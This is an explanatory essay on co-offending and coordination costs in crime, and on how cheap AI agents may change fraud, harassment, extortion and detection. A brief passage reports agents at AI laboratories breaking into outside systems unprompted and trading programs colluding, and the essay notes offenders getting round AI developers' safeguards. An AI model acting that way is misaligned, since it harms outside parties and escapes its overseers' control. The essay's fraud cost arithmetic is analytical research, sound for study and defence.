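# How cheap coordination by AI agents changes crime, detection and deterrence

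## Why do some crimes need accomplices, and what do accomplices cost?

Criminologists call it co-offending when two or more people commit a crime together. An accomplice is someone who knowingly helps. An offender who wants accomplices has to find, instruct, supervise and pay them, and trust them not to talk. Together, these burdens make up the crime's coordination cost. A lone shoplifter has none, but for a crime in many places at once the cost can be so high that hardly anyone attempts it. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision, can now do some of the work that such crimes used to need people for. How much difference this makes depends on how far coordination cost was limiting those crimes.

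In a telephone fraud, one person can ring a pensioner, pose as her bank's security department and spend an afternoon persuading her to move her savings. Doing the same in fifty towns that afternoon takes about fifty callers, because one person can hold only one long conversation at a time. The organiser has to search for people who are willing, competent and not working for the police. Each caller must learn the story, and so learns enough about the scheme to describe it to a detective. Somebody has to supervise them, because a caller may be lazy, or may keep a victim's money and report that she hung up. The callers also want more pay than a lawful call centre offers, because they risk prison. If two of them quarrel over a share, no court will settle it. Any of them can also betray the rest when police arrest him for something else, whether that week or three years later.

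### Finding people

The criminologist Pierre Tremblay argued in 1993 that whether an offender commits a crime depends partly on finding suitable accomplices, and that some offenders look for them in vain. He thought much of the older research was wrong to take the supply of accomplices for granted. Offenders judge who is suitable and make trade-offs, and in his view those choices affect how long their criminal careers last and which crimes they commit. Weerman (2003), in *Co-Offending as Social Exchange*, adds that how often people offend with others varies considerably by type of offence and by offender, and that young people do it more. A teenager who wants one companion for a burglary can ask a friend, but an organiser who wants fifty callers will soon run out of friends and have to approach people whose discretion is unknown, and each approach is a risk.

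### Why illegal firms stay small

*The Organization of Illegal Markets*, by Reuter (1985), an economist then at the Rand Corporation, gives the fullest account of the other drawbacks of accomplices. In the mid-1970s he and Jonathan Rubinstein studied bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game (an illegal lottery) in New York. They found many small, often short-lived firms that mostly competed with one another, whereas official agencies held that a single group controlled such markets through violence and corrupt police. Reuter's 1983 book *Disorganized Crime* also draws on this fieldwork. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it could not identify and coerce all the rivals its customers might turn to.

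Reuter thought the result would hold outside New York, and he derived it from the effects of illegality on a business. Courts will not enforce its contracts, police can seize its assets, and everyone in it risks arrest. He also assumed that police rank the people in a market by importance and that a minor figure can usually stay free by informing on a bigger one. Employees are therefore the main danger to the entrepreneur, because they know the most about him.

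The obvious defence against informers is to keep accomplices ignorant. The workers who dilute a wholesaler's heroin may never learn his name. But small, separate work groups lose economies of scale, cost more to manage and raise the wage bill. An employee who works beside many others also wants compensation, because any of them could inform on him. Reuter reckoned that most of the cost of supplying illegal goods and services is payment to labour, much of it for risk.

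Accomplices are harder to supervise from a distance. An agent in another city (Reuter means a human agent) earns less than the boss and has less to lose, so he may take risks that the boss would not. The boss cannot see him take them and will have trouble punishing him if he informs. Reuter compares this with the beer industry. Just after Prohibition, each American city had its local brewers; fifty years later, a handful of national firms sold everywhere. Bigger breweries and better transport were part of the reason, but so were national advertising, quick bank transfers and cheap communication, which let a head office keep watch on distant branches. Illegal firms could use little of this, because advertising alerts the police as well as customers, written records are evidence, and a tapped telephone can expose everyone on the line. Reuter wrote before encrypted messaging, which has presumably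 made communication safer but not made distant agents more reliable.

Reuter considered credit possibly the most important constraint on the growth of illegal firms. A bookmaker cannot show a lender audited books or pledge collateral that a court would recover, and if he goes to prison there may be no firm left to repay the loan. Lenders cannot tell careful borrowers from reckless ones, so they charge everyone the rate for reckless borrowers, and the careful ones stop borrowing. The firm then has to fund its growth from profits during its founder's working life, which an arrest could end at any time.

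Reuter argued that illegality makes firms smaller than they would be if the trade were lawful, but he did not quantify any of the causes. He allowed for exceptions, chiefly where a corrupt police force has sole jurisdiction and can in effect sell a monopoly.

### Trust without courts

Criminals do work together, so they must have some substitute for a contract. *Codes of the Underworld*, the sociologist Gambetta's study of how criminals communicate, describes some strange substitutes, including deliberate self-harm and disclosing one's own crimes. A criminal who gives a partner proof of his own offence can no longer cheat that partner safely, because the partner can go to the police.

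Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested this on 186 students in Bologna. Two players decide separately whether to join a venture. If either declines, each gets €4.50. If both join, one of them, chosen at random, holds the proceeds. That player can share, which gives each €6.50, or run off, which gives the runner €8.50 and costs the other €1. A selfish player who expects the same of others should decline, since an even chance of gaining €8.50 or losing €1 is worth €3.75, less than the €4.50 from declining. Gambetta and Przepiorka classed 94 students as "hawks" because they chose to run at least three times in the first eight rounds.

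In one later version of the game, a hawk could show the label to a partner, who could then pay 50 cents to impose a €4 penalty on the hawk. If two hawks had both shown their labels, each could choose to punish only if the other did, which is a form of mutual deterrence. Gambetta and Przepiorka report that the students understood the advantage of compromising themselves and used it to cooperate.

The experiment was meant to test only the logic of the method, and its subjects were students playing for a few euros, not armed robbers. Even in theory, the method works only if the authorities are likely to punish an offence once someone reports it and unlikely to discover it on their own. It also seems to suit pairs better than large groups. In a group of fifty, a secret that binds a member to everyone else is known to forty-nine others, any of whom might use it to bargain with a prosecutor.

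Carlo Morselli and colleagues formalised the general dilemma in 2007 as a trade-off between efficiency and security. A group whose members share information works faster and adapts better, but any member the police catch can give away more. Baccara and Bar-Isaac had used the same trade-off in *How to Organize Crime* (2006) to explain why some criminal groups form hierarchies and others form cells.

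Whether a criminal group does better by favouring efficiency or secrecy depends on how heavily the police enforce the law. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, March 2026) models drug trafficking groups over five years, using details from a large investigation of a Camorra organisation in Naples. Groups built for efficiency did better under light enforcement, but groups built for secrecy were more likely to survive as arrests increased, partly because their lower exposure delayed the arrests. The simulation is calibrated on one case, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

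### The arithmetic of betrayal

A group that depends on secrecy is more likely to be exposed the larger it is. Suppose each accomplice independently has a probability q of exposing the group in a given year, and one exposure brings down everyone. A group of n people then survives the year with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 5%, that probability is about 60% for ten people, 8% for the fifty callers, and 0.6% for a hundred people.

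The 5% is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate a real rate, to ask whether something like a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He used three American scandals that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumed at least a 50% chance of exposure by then, and calculated a yearly rate per person. His results range from 4.09 in a million for the NSA to 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI, all far below 5%. The survival formula gives very different estimates of how large a secret group can be, depending on which of these rates is used.

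| Yearly chance that a member exposes the group | 10 people survive the year | 100 people | 1,000 people | Group size with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (illustration) | 60% | 0.6% | practically nil | about 14 |
| 1% (illustration) | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, FBI) | 99.8% | 98% | 78% | about 2,800 |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, NSA) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | about 169,000 |

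Grimes chose his inputs to favour the conspirators. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as parties to the secret, although far fewer can have known of it, and for the FBI he used about 500 forensic staff. With only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of that scandal, his method gives a leak rate of roughly 0.4% a year, eighteen times higher than with 500.

Critics also faulted Grimes's mathematics. In a comment on the journal's website titled *Responses do not address the heart of the mathematical flaws*, mjrobbins (2016) objected that the conclusions survived the error only because Grimes had tested his model on too narrow a range of cases. The magazine Little Atoms also published a critique whose writer had the support of several statisticians. One error is easy to check. Grimes treated the probability of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks. Because a probability cannot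 exceed one, his formula gives even a plot of a million people a 37% chance of lasting the year. The error matters for very large groups, but correcting it lowers his three leak rates by at most about 6%.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that were never discovered, so nobody knows what share of conspiracies fail. If well-kept secrets are missing from the data, the true exposure rate is lower than the known cases suggest. Grimes concedes that this may bias his estimate but thinks he counted the people involved generously enough to more than offset it, which his data can't confirm. Hagen also rightly notes that many plots need secrecy only for a while. If each person has a 5% chance per year of exposing the plot, a hundred people have about a 91% chance of keeping it secret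 for a week. This helps criminals less than it helps governments, because the fifty callers can finish their work in an afternoon and still go to prison because of what one of them says three years later.

Criminals also have more reason to talk than Grimes's civil servants. Reuter's minor figures could gain their freedom by naming a colleague, but prosecutors were making no such offer to NSA staff. A realistic q for a criminal group is therefore probably well above Grimes's figures, but nobody seems to have measured it. In some respects, though, the formula overstates the risk. Betrayals tend to cluster, so more groups have none than the formula predicts, and a person who knows little can expose little, which is one attraction of hiring strangers for a single task. Even with these corrections, risk compounds with each knowledgeable person added.

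### How mafias and cartels grow anyway

Some criminal organisations are nevertheless very large. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, estimated that Mexican cartels had about 175,000 members in 2022, which would make them collectively the country's fifth-largest employer. The estimate comes from a model of 150 groups, which gain members by recruitment and lose them to arrest, fighting and internal instability.

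The estimate of cartel membership is based on limited data. The model assumes that 10% of the country's killings and disappearances, and 5% of its imprisonments, are losses of cartel members. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, criticises the model for simply postulating a share of deaths. Varying the assumed losses gave totals between 160,000 and 185,000, but the modellers chose the range of losses to test. Even if the true figure were half as large, the cartels would be a counterexample to any rule that illegal groups must be small.

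The survival formula does not apply to the cartels because they do not depend on secrecy in the way a fraud ring does. Everyone knows that they exist, and one member's arrest does not bring down the rest. In the model, the cartels lost about 5,700 people to arrest in 2021, some 3% of their membership, and another 6,500 to fighting with each other, but they recruited 19,300. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues calculate that the cartels would have collapsed without at least 350 to 370 recruits a week. Of the 285,000 people who belonged at some point in the decade to 2022, an estimated 18% were dead and 20% in prison by the end of it. Coordination on this scale continuously uses up people as well as money. Most of the 150 groups were small and local.

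Reuter describes other ways to hold a criminal organisation together, though he is writing about illegal entrepreneurs in general, not mafias specifically. One is to employ relatives, who are more likely to be loyal and to expect the job to last. An employer can also bring outsiders into an extended or fictive family, but only a few before the claim of kinship stops being credible. Another is to pay above the market rate, which raises costs directly.

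The third is fear. The boss must hire toughs to acquire a reputation, and he must also pay his innocent employees extra, because he punishes on suspicion and will sometimes punish the wrong person. A fearsome reputation eventually saves money, since he needs fewer toughs to back it up, but it also attracts the police. If a loan shark tells a debtor which gangster's money he has borrowed, the debtor becomes afraid to inform but also learns a name he can trade to a detective.

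### AI agents and the people who direct them

The costs described so far arise because the helpers are people. Definitions of an AI agent vary. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) borrows one that requires autonomy (acting without constant instruction), social ability (dealing with other programs or people), reactivity (responding to changes) and pro-activeness (taking steps of its own towards a goal). A program that is given a list of people to contact, then calls them, adapts to their replies and records the results would qualify, but a chatbot that only answers a question would not.

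Campedelli uses Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas's division of AI crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. In a crime with AI, a person uses the system as a tool. Corrupting a company's training data is a crime against AI. Crimes by AI result largely from the system's own autonomy, as when trading programs learn to collude. Campedelli also separates three kinds of machine conduct. Deviant behaviour departs from what people expect of the system, even if it breaks no rule. Unlawful behaviour breaks a law or regulation, such as a privacy rule. Criminal behaviour falls under the criminal law, as fraud does.

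Campedelli argues that criminologists have focused too long on AI as a tool and should study how agents interact with each other. He now has real cases to draw on. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examine incidents from 2026 in which agents being trained or evaluated at AI laboratories broke into or interfered with outside systems without being told to. They call the agents deviant rather than criminal because, they argue, "criminal" implies an intent the systems lack.

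Coordination cost matters when a human offender, the operator, wants a crime committed and would otherwise have to recruit people to commit it. These are crimes with AI, however much latitude the agents have in choosing their steps. The agents are not accomplices, because an accomplice is a person who knows what he is helping with. They take no share of the proceeds and face no prison sentence that they could bargain to reduce. They may refuse the task, and the company that runs them may keep records as useful to a detective as a witness would be. But an operator who uses fifty agents instead of fifty callers counts as a group of one in the survival formula, or two or three if the scheme still needs people to receive the money. The number of calls he can make then depends on other limits.

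## What limits an offender when software does the accomplices' work?

An operator who no longer pays callers still has to choose whom to call. When the motive is money, an operation is profitable on average if d × V exceeds c, where d is the share of targets who yield, V is the operator's gain from each one who does, and c is the cost of each attempt, successful or not.

Take a small fraud that brings in $70 from each victim. At $2 of human labour per attempt, it pays only if more than 2.9% of targets yield, or one in 35. At 2 cents of computing, 0.03% is enough, or one in 3,500. The 2 cents is a round number but a realistic one: Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had language models act out a scam with a $70 fee for about 2.5 cents of computing per simulated payment. Over 10,000 attempts, the difference looks like this:

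| Share of targets who yield | Takings | Profit at $2 per attempt | Profit at 2 cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $35,000 | $15,000 | $34,800 |
| 1% | $7,000 | −$13,000 | $6,800 |
| 0.1% | $700 | −$19,300 | $500 |
| 0.01% | $70 | −$19,930 | −$130 |

The targets in the middle two rows are too sceptical to be profitable for a fraudster who pays wages, but not for one who pays for computing. Cheaper attempts also make poorer people worth approaching. If 1% of them fall for the fraud, an operator who spends $2 per attempt must take more than $200 from each victim to make a profit, while one who spends 2 cents must take more than $2.

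The formula leaves out what an offender spends before the first attempt, which can be the largest cost in computer crime. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. They have also had to choose between treating millions of victims alike and studying a few closely. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models weaken both constraints, because they can find simple flaws in obscure programs and adapt an attack to each victim. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes a similar case about extortion. Its prototype used about 70 cents of computing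 per run, not counting the cost of collecting a ransom. Average ransom payments exceeded $2 million at the time, so victims whom gangs once thought too small could become worth extorting.

Language models cost less than people but sometimes more than older software. When Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and card numbers, a conventional tool cost $1.50. The most cost-efficient language models cost $60 to $100, although they found about twice as many passwords. Language models therefore save offenders the most money in crimes that need conversation or judgement, which older software could not provide.

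### Why fraudsters had to be choosy

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, spent several years asking why most internet users come to so little harm despite poor defences. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from non-scalable attacks, which take effort for each person. In his example, $2,800 pays for either 350 million spam emails or an hour's minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. An attacker who targets people individually can compete only by finding victims worth far more than average.

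Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go*, argued that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, even if it would work well on particular people. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

In the fraud where a stranger offers a share of a West African fortune, sending the emails costs almost nothing, but persuading the people who reply takes labour, so only the first stage scales (Herley, 2016, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*). Anyone who replies but never pays is a false positive, a target who uses up effort and yields nothing. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why the story is so absurd. A plausible email would draw replies from many people who would see through the fraud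 only after the scammer had spent hours on them. An absurd one repels nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the people who reply are mostly those most likely to pay.

False positives matter more when willing victims are rare. If one person in 10,000 would pay $70 and each attempt costs $2, the fraudster needs one success in 35 to break even. He must pick targets by a sign that is nearly 300 times as common among people who would pay as among everyone else. By comparison, mammograms give a positive result about 14 times as often for women with cancer as for women without it, according to figures Herley cites. If the fraudster tries only the most promising targets, he will miss most of the people who would have paid. In Herley's 2012 analysis, a tenfold fall in the density of victims can mean a thousandfold fall in the number found.

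Signs that someone is a willing victim also become less reliable as willing victims become rarer. Suppose a sign is right 90% of the time when one person in a hundred is willing. Herley calculates that the same sign is right 0.09% of the time when only one in 100,000 is willing. His approximation fails at probabilities as high as 90%, and the exact figure is about 0.9%, but his point still holds because the sign is wrong about 99% of the time.

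When software writes the replies, the assumption that each one takes human labour no longer holds. At 2 cents per attempt, the fraudster in the example needs one success in 3,500 attempts, and he can choose targets by a sign that is only three times as common among willing victims as among other people. He can replace the absurd story with a plausible one and talk to all the doubters it attracts.

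Cheap attempts also help with what Herley calls a Catch-22, in which a fraudster must find many good targets before learning to recognise them. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, finding 100 victims takes a million attempts, which cost $2 million with human callers and $20,000 with software. An operator using software would recover $7,000 from the 100 victims and might accept the $13,000 loss to learn whom to approach next.

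These conversations still do not scale by Herley's definition, because twice as many cost twice as much. But profit depends on how large the costs are, and his definition only considers how fast they grow. He is still right that gains are finite and that costs never reach zero. If costs did reach zero, he observes, spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

Defenders may still be able to use false positives, which are targets that look promising to an attacker but yield nothing. Herley proposed creating phantom targets to waste attackers' effort. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a scammer who pays for every turn of a conversation without knowing whether the target is an automated decoy. The scammer loses money once decoys are common enough, and cheaper conversation raises that threshold. In the $70 fraud, if 5% of genuine targets pay, decoys wipe out the profit when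 they make up 43% of all targets at $2 per attempt, but 99.4% at 2 cents. Decoys that prolong the conversation would cost the scammer more, so they would not need to be quite that common.

### What runs out next

In practice, a crime needs more than conversation, and the scarcest of its other requirements, the bottleneck, limits how often an offender can commit it. This limit applies even if every attempt is profitable on average, when the formula seems to imply that an offender should make unlimited attempts. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues analyse cybercrime as a kind of entrepreneurship and ask what inhibits each crime's growth and where that growth eventually stops. Software that replaces callers removes one bottleneck, and the next scarcest requirement then limits the offender.

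A hypothetical operator spends $200 a day on 10,000 conversations and takes $7,000 from the 1% of people who yield. His own attention may run out first. If one conversation in a hundred needs three minutes of his judgement, he works five hours a day, and ten times as many conversations would take fifty hours a day. More reliable agents would interrupt him less often. Still, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels, found that automation is easy to set up but hard to manage at scale. Managing it takes skill, though not necessarily technical skill.

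He also needs accounts or phone numbers to start the conversations. If a platform closes each account after 20 conversations, he needs 500 new accounts a day. At $2 per account, the cost of an attempt rises from 2 cents to 12, and the yield he needs to break even rises sixfold, to 0.17%. Squire left accounts and listings out of the test, so its figure of 2.5 cents excludes these costs. Hughes and colleagues saw more discussion of "phone farms" after January 2026. These are collections of real handsets that offenders keep because technology companies restrict what one device can do. The handsets are a physical cost of a crime that otherwise uses only software. Defenders can add to such costs. Herley suggests that a small charge per message, an old proposal against spam, might also work against other scalable attacks.

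The operator then needs accounts to receive the hundred victims' payments. If a bank or payment company freezes each account after ten payments, the operator needs ten new ones every day. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong*, argue that emptying an account is much harder than stealing its password, so thieves depend on money mules, people whose bank accounts receive or pass on stolen money. Stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlock, which suggests that passwords are not the scarce resource.

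Some crimes need a person to be physically present. Software can phone a thousand houses in an afternoon, but a person still has to carry out the television, so that part of a burglary takes roughly as much coordination as before.

Even a crime with no physical part has a limited number of targets. If a million people use the marketplace where the operator works, he has approached all of them after 100 days. A second round should yield less, because the most credulous have already paid and some of the others have learned to recognise the story. In the forums, Hughes and colleagues found complaints of this kind from users who lived off romance fraud. These users thought that some potential victims had turned to chatbots for company and that automated messages had made others warier. These are offenders' impressions rather than counts of victims, but offenders have good reason to notice when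 their income falls.

Offenders also compete with each other for victims. Herley pointed out in a 2013 talk that when independent attackers target the same people, the return to each falls. Suppose the 10,000 people in the example can lose only $7,000 a day in total, and whoever reaches a victim first gets the money. Each new offender spends $200 a day to compete for a share. The average profit reaches zero when there are 35 offenders, who together make 350,000 attempts to steal the same $7,000. Nobody owns the stock of victims, so nobody gains by holding back, as in a fishery open to every boat. Cheap attempts could therefore increase the number of fraudulent calls far more than the amount stolen. Hughes and colleagues describe something similar among forum users who fill websites with text to earn advertising money. As returns per page fell, these users produced more pages with language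 models, which saturated the market further.

Finally, an operator depends on companies that can cut him off, such as an AI provider, a telephone network, a marketplace or a bank. He can do without the AI provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, but he still needs the others. The larger his operation, the more easily they can notice him. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that AI developers' safeguards hinder large-scale crime even when offenders can get round them, because doing so repeatedly takes time and money.

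The tightest of these limits determines how many operations an offender can run. An offender whose receiving accounts are full gains nothing from another 10,000 conversations, however cheap they are. Defenders also gain little by making conversations more expensive if the offender is short of accounts.

### One discovery can expose thousands of operations

While fifty human callers have different voices, and probably different telephones and ways of telling the story, fifty agents under one operator are likely to share software, accounts, payment routes and habits. In Squire's test, for example, all 33 phone numbers that the models invented came from a range reserved for fiction.

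Suppose an offender runs 10,000 operations a day, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leading a bank or a detective to something they all have in common. He then has a 37% chance of escaping discovery for one day and a 5% chance for three days. The formula is the same as the one for the survival of criminal groups, with operations in place of accomplices. If 10,000 unconnected offenders each committed one of these crimes, the same rate of discovery would expose about one of them a day and leave the rest untouched. So an operator who escapes the risk of informers takes on another risk that also grows with the size of his business.

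Exposure may not lead to arrest, since a bank can block a whole set of accounts without learning who controls them. An operator can also divide his operations into sets that share less. But he has to pay for and look after each set separately, which takes attention and loses some of the savings of scale, much as small work groups did for Reuter's heroin wholesalers. Defenders have long searched for reused text, and language models can help him avoid detection by wording every message differently, though this does not hide a shared payment route. Hughes and colleagues found forum users adopting models to vary their wording, but with substantial human effort.

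Agents that run on the same model may also all fail in the same way on the same day, for instance after its developer tightens the safeguards. Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are good enough for criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That holds when failures are independent and nobody notices them, but a suspicious target may report a failed attempt.

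### Many lone offenders or a few large suppliers?

If one person can do the work of a gang, the obvious forecast is many lone offenders. Williams comes close to this view in *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Williams says that a criminal enterprise often costs less than $500 to start, that beginners can rent the tools they lack, and that closing one supplier achieves little because its customers move to another. When the ransomware group LockBit vanished, many of the affiliates who had carried out its attacks moved to newer brands such as RansomHub. Williams offers little support for the figures, but the economic reasoning is sound, if incomplete.

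Agents also reduce illegal firms' need for credit, the shortage that Reuter thought might matter most to them. In a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the *Silicon den* researchers compared cybercriminals to people running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". An operator who buys conversations at 2 cents each can start very small and pay for growth out of daily takings.

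The opposite forecast, that a few suppliers will come to dominate, rests on reliability. A ransomware attack may depend on one group for the deceptive emails, another for the malicious program and a third for negotiating with victims. If a crime needs five such suppliers and each delivers 90% of the time, it succeeds only 59% of the time. This gives an organisation a reason to use AI to do all five jobs itself rather than depend on others. Buyers of criminal tools would then prefer the most reliable product, and weaker sellers would leave the market or join stronger ones. A few large organisations would end up selling complete services to smaller gangs. Herley's work lends this forecast some support, since he thought it likely that specialists in infrastructure already captured much of the value in cybercrime.

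This argument assumes that buyers can tell a reliable product from a bad one, which is hard in a market without courts or honest advertising. Hughes and colleagues saw more outright scams on the forums in 2026, usually by sellers who pretended to resell access to AI models. A dominant supplier would also be an obvious target for the police, and seizing it could expose many customers at once. If AI makes all five jobs easy enough for one organisation to take over, one person may be able to do them too.

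The forecasts are compatible if many lone operators rent from a few suppliers. Hughes and colleagues describe a possible future like this, in which individuals buy a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" and run it with little effort. They contrast it with "vibercrime", in which AI helps with coding and routine tasks but the business of cybercrime changes little. In data up to mid-2026, they found elements of both and little disruption. They found no market for AI services that would run the logistics of a crime, though they would have expected one by then if the tools worked well. Their data came from forums that anyone can join, so closed professional groups could have been further ahead.

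Most of the adoption they did find was of mainstream commercial products, not tools built for crime. The main suppliers of criminal labour may therefore, for now, be lawful AI companies, which can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. A criminal supplier would have to offer something that neither these companies nor a free open-weight model provides. Judging by the other bottlenecks, that might be working accounts, phone numbers and ways of getting paid.

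## Which crimes should become common, and which should stay rare?

If coordination cost is what keeps a crime rare, cheap agents should make it more frequent. Crimes that are rare for other reasons should stay rare. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. At the scale the offender wants, does the crime take more hands or hours than he has?
2. Can he do the work by message, call or code?
3. Are suitable targets plentiful?
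4. Can he get the result without another person?

The answer to the first question depends on what the offender wants. Someone who wants to kill his business partner has a single victim and can usually act alone. A fraudster wants as many victims as he can get, but soon runs out of time to pursue more. If the answer is no, a lack of accomplices wasn't limiting the crime, so software that replaces them changes little. The offender still has to find people if the answer to the second or fourth question is no, and he will run out of victims if the answer to the third is no.

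| Crime | More than one person's hands or hours? | By message, call or code? | Plentiful targets? | Result without another person? | Prediction and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: payments need accounts | A common crime grows and fits each victim better, because conversation used to take labour |
| False benefit or refund claims | Yes, in bulk | Yes | Yes | Mostly: the payer sends the money | A common crime grows, because each claim is paperwork |
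| Sexual extortion | Yes, in bulk | Yes | Yes | Partly: payments need accounts | A common crime grows, because one offender can keep up many conversations |
| Harassment or intimidation of many people at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A rare crime becomes much more common, because the messages are the whole crime |
| Hoax emergency calls about many places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: the police come unwittingly | A rare crime becomes much more common, because calling was most of the work |
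| Data extortion | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Mostly | An uncommon crime becomes more common, because small organisations now repay the effort |
| Coordinated shop theft | Yes | Only the planning | Yes | No | Little change, because people must carry and sell the goods |
| Sabotage | Often | Only against computers | Yes | Only against computers | Remote attacks grow; physical ones stay rare unless strangers will do them for pay |
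| Burglary | Seldom | No | Yes | Usually | Little change, because one burglar is enough and he has to be there |
| Homicide | Seldom | No | No: usually one particular person | Usually | Stays rare, because killers seldom lack help |

Harassment is the clearest case of a crime that AI agents could make more common. A fraudster has to get money out of his victims and through a bank, so a shortage of receiving accounts can limit him. Someone who wants to frighten every witness in a trial only needs them to read his messages. But few people may want to frighten hundreds of others, since harassment usually grows out of a grievance against one person. Even after a tenfold increase, mass intimidation could remain far rarer than fraud.

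Fraud was already common before AI agents. Statistics Canada's *Incidents involving co-offending and group crime, by selected offences, Canada, 2011* lists 27,992 frauds that police cleared that year, against 813 extortions. Most fraud is therefore likely to change through more victims per offender, or larger losses per victim because the story suits each one better. If 1,000 fraudsters go from 20 victims each to 60, there are 40,000 more victims without any new fraudsters. Banks and police have procedures for fraud, even if these are overloaded, but they may have none for a crime that used to happen twice a year and now happens every week.

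The number of victims per offender is a better test of these predictions than crime totals alone, since fraud could grow for many reasons. It should rise severalfold for fraud, harassment and hoax calls, and hardly at all for burglary. The prediction for harassment fails if agents become cheaper and better over three years but cases in which one person harasses fifty or more people do not at least double. If burglary and shop theft rise as fast as harassment, the cause is probably something that affects all crime, such as poverty or a shortage of police.

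### How much crime do groups commit?

Usually only a small minority of recorded offences involve more than one offender, though nobody can count the crimes that failed because the offender couldn't find an accomplice. In data from a large English police force, van Mastrigt and Farrington (2009) found that groups committed 10% of the offences cleared between 2002 and 2005, and that 22% of offenders took part in them. The second figure is higher because each group offence adds two or more people to the count. *Co-offending in Canada, 2011*, by Carrington, Brennan and colleagues, reports almost the same result, 11% of incidents and 23% of offenders. Bright, Whelan and Morselli (2020), in *Understanding the structure and composition of co-offending networks in Australia*, found lower rates from 2011 to 2015, with groups committing 6% of offences in Melbourne and 4% in Sydney. They think differences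 in how police collect and code the data explain some of the gap.

Averages over all crime hide large differences between crimes, as one long dispute shows. Stolzenberg and D'Alessio (2008), in *Co-Offending and the Age-Crime Curve*, analysed 466,311 arrests in seven American states and found that people of every age, including juveniles, mostly offend alone. Zimring and Laqueur (2015), in *Kids, Groups, and Crime*, went back to the same year's arrests and separated them by offence. Among young offenders, groups then dominated every serious crime except rape and aggravated assault. The Canadian figures, which cover offenders of all ages, also vary widely:

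| Offence (Canada, 2011, cleared incidents) | Two or more offenders | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine trafficking or production | 36% | 11% |
| Robbery | 32% | 12% |
| Arson | 30% | 10% |
| Breaking and entering | 26% | 10% |
| Cannabis possession | 21% | 6% |
| Extortion | 19% | 5% |
| Theft of $5,000 or under | 15% | 3% |
| Homicide | 14% | 6% |
| Fraud | 12% | 3% |
| Threats | 5% | 1% |
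| Indecent or harassing phone calls | 5% | 1% |

These figures cover only crimes that people committed. They omit, for example, a plan to threaten five hundred people that was never carried out because it needed too many people. The figures therefore don't disprove the predictions, even though threats and harassing calls, which agents can take over most completely, almost always have a lone offender, while burglary, which agents can do very little of, often has two.

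The groups in the records are also much smaller than the ones that matter here. In Canada, 76% of group offences involved two people, and fewer than 2% involved six or more. Bright and colleagues removed every event with twelve or more offenders, because a few such events could distort their picture of who offends with whom. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a fraud with fifty callers would not have appeared in their results even if police had arrested all fifty.

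Arrest data can also misstate the share of crimes committed by groups. Carrington and colleagues could include only cleared incidents, about 47% of the total, because police cannot say how many people committed a crime if they have identified none of them. *Co-Offending and Arrest* finds in American data that groups are more likely than lone offenders to be arrested for robbery and homicide, but less likely for assault. If Canadian police caught robbery groups twice as readily as lone robbers, the true group share of robberies would be about 19%, not 32%. The data can understate group crime too, because a pair of burglars counts as a lone offender if police identify only one of them.

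### Company is not always help

A high group share doesn't necessarily mean that a crime requires a group. Cannabis possession takes one person, yet its group share in Canada was higher than that of extortion or fraud, presumably because people smoke together and the police find them together.

Many burglars and robbers may have partners for reasons that are not very practical. Bright and colleagues take three explanations from Weerman: offenders learn crime from friends or give in to pressure from them, people with traits such as low self-control end up in the same groups, or offenders expect a joint crime to be easier, safer and more profitable. Only in the third explanation do offenders choose accomplices for practical help. In Canada, 44% of accused people aged 12 to 17 had offended with someone else, compared with 19% of adults. *Beyond Peer Homophily* (D'Alessio, Stolzenberg and Flexon,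 2026) cites experiments in which the mere presence of friends made teenagers take more risks, an effect the researchers did not see in adults. If a teenager breaks into a house because his friends are watching, an AI agent would not replace them.

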